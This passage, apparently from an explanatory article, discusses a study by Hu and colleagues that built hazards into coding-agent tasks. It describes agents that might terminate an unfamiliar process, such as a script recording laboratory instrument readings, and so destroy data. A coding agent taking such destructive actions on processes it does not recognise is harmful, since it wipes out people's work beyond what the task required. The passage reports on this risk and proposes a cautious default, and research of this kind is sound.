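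Hu and colleagues built a hazard into every task, so their figures don't measure how often agents cause harm in normal work, and newer models may do better. But coding agents will keep encountering programs unlike any in their training. An agent might have learned to protect databases and model-training jobs and still not recognise a script that records readings from a laboratory instrument. If it leaves unfamiliar processes running by default, it can avoid destroying the readings without recognising the script.
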